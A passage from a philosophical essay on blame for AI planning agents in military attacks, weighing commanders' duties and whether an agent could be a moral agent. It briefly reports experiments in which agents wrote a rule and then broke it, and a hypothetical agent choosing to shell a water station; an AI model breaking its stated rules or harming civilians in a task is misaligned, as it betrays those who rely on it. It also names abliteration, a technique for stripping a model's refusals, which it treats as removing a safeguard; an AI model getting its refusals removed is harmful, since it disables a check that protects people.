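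The Mahmudiyah case shows that people who share responsibility do not divide a fixed amount of blame. If two people push a car off a cliff together, each is responsible for destroying it, and neither becomes twice as guilty if the other turns out to have been sleepwalking.

The argument that the commander's share of the blame grows when an agent plans the attack is based on duties. A commander can reasonably leave some of the checking to a major who planned the attack, but not to an agent, because an agent has no duty to check anything. This supports Nichols's view that the subordinate's share falls on the commander.

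Schieman's comparison with teenagers also supports greater duties. Teenagers can seem as capable as adults while lacking some of an adult's moral understanding, so the law limits what they may do. He thinks commanders should similarly give agents less freedom than their technical skill might seem to justify.

The arguments from Mahmudiyah and from duties are compatible. Replacing the major with an agent gives the commander more to do, and therefore more ways to fail, but it doesn't make any particular failure worse. A commander who makes every check the major would have made deserves no extra blame if the plan still goes wrong. At the bridge, the commander approved an unconfirmed target without asking about it. That would have been careless with a human planner too, but the commander had even less excuse with an agent, because no major had a duty to check the target.

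Blaming the commander more can't replace everything a human planner would have provided. Sparrow thinks grieving relatives should be able to learn who was responsible and what their reasons were. The commander can explain the decision to approve Plan A. But however harshly the commander is punished, nobody can tell the families what the agent was thinking when it chose the water station, if it was thinking at all.

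### Whether an agent could bear some of the blame

Some planning agents can discuss ethics and refuse requests, which might make them moral agents. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whom both Matthias and Himmelreich cite, think responsibility depends largely on whether someone's way of making decisions responds to reasons, including moral ones. An agent would seem to meet much of that standard if it refused to shell a water station, gave the civilians' need for water as its reason, and did the same in similar cases.

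In some experiments, agents wrote out a rule and then broke it. This is a reason to distrust them, but it doesn't prove that they can't be responsible, because people who know that something is wrong and do it anyway are the clearest examples of guilt.

Sparrow would demand much more, arguing that a machine could be responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that moves us. If we later discovered that the machine was innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. He doubts that any machine will meet this standard. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the view that punishment would have no appropriate subject. Pyle argues that moral reasoning requires will and consciousness, and so doubts that machines can do more than imitate it. But it is far from obvious that recognising a reason and acting on it requires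 consciousness.

Current military practice suggests a more practical objection. Nichols uses a technique called abliteration to remove his own agents' tendency to refuse. He would let military engineers do the same, then have officials test the altered model before a unit receives it. If technicians can remove an agent's refusals before a mission, those refusals are a poor substitute for a subordinate's conscience. Drugs or threats can also overcome a soldier's conscience, but an army that used them routinely would be wronging the soldier. If an AI agent were a full moral agent, abliteration might wrong it too, and an army could no longer treat the agent's refusals as a technical setting.

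An AI agent's refusals can be useful even if it isn't a moral agent. A smoke alarm isn't a moral agent either, but a landlord who disconnects one deserves more blame if tenants die in a fire. If a commander orders engineers to remove an agent's refusals and nobody adds another check, the commander has removed a safeguard and should answer for that decision. If the agent turned out to be a moral agent, it could share the blame for a bad plan, but the commander would still have to answer for approving it.
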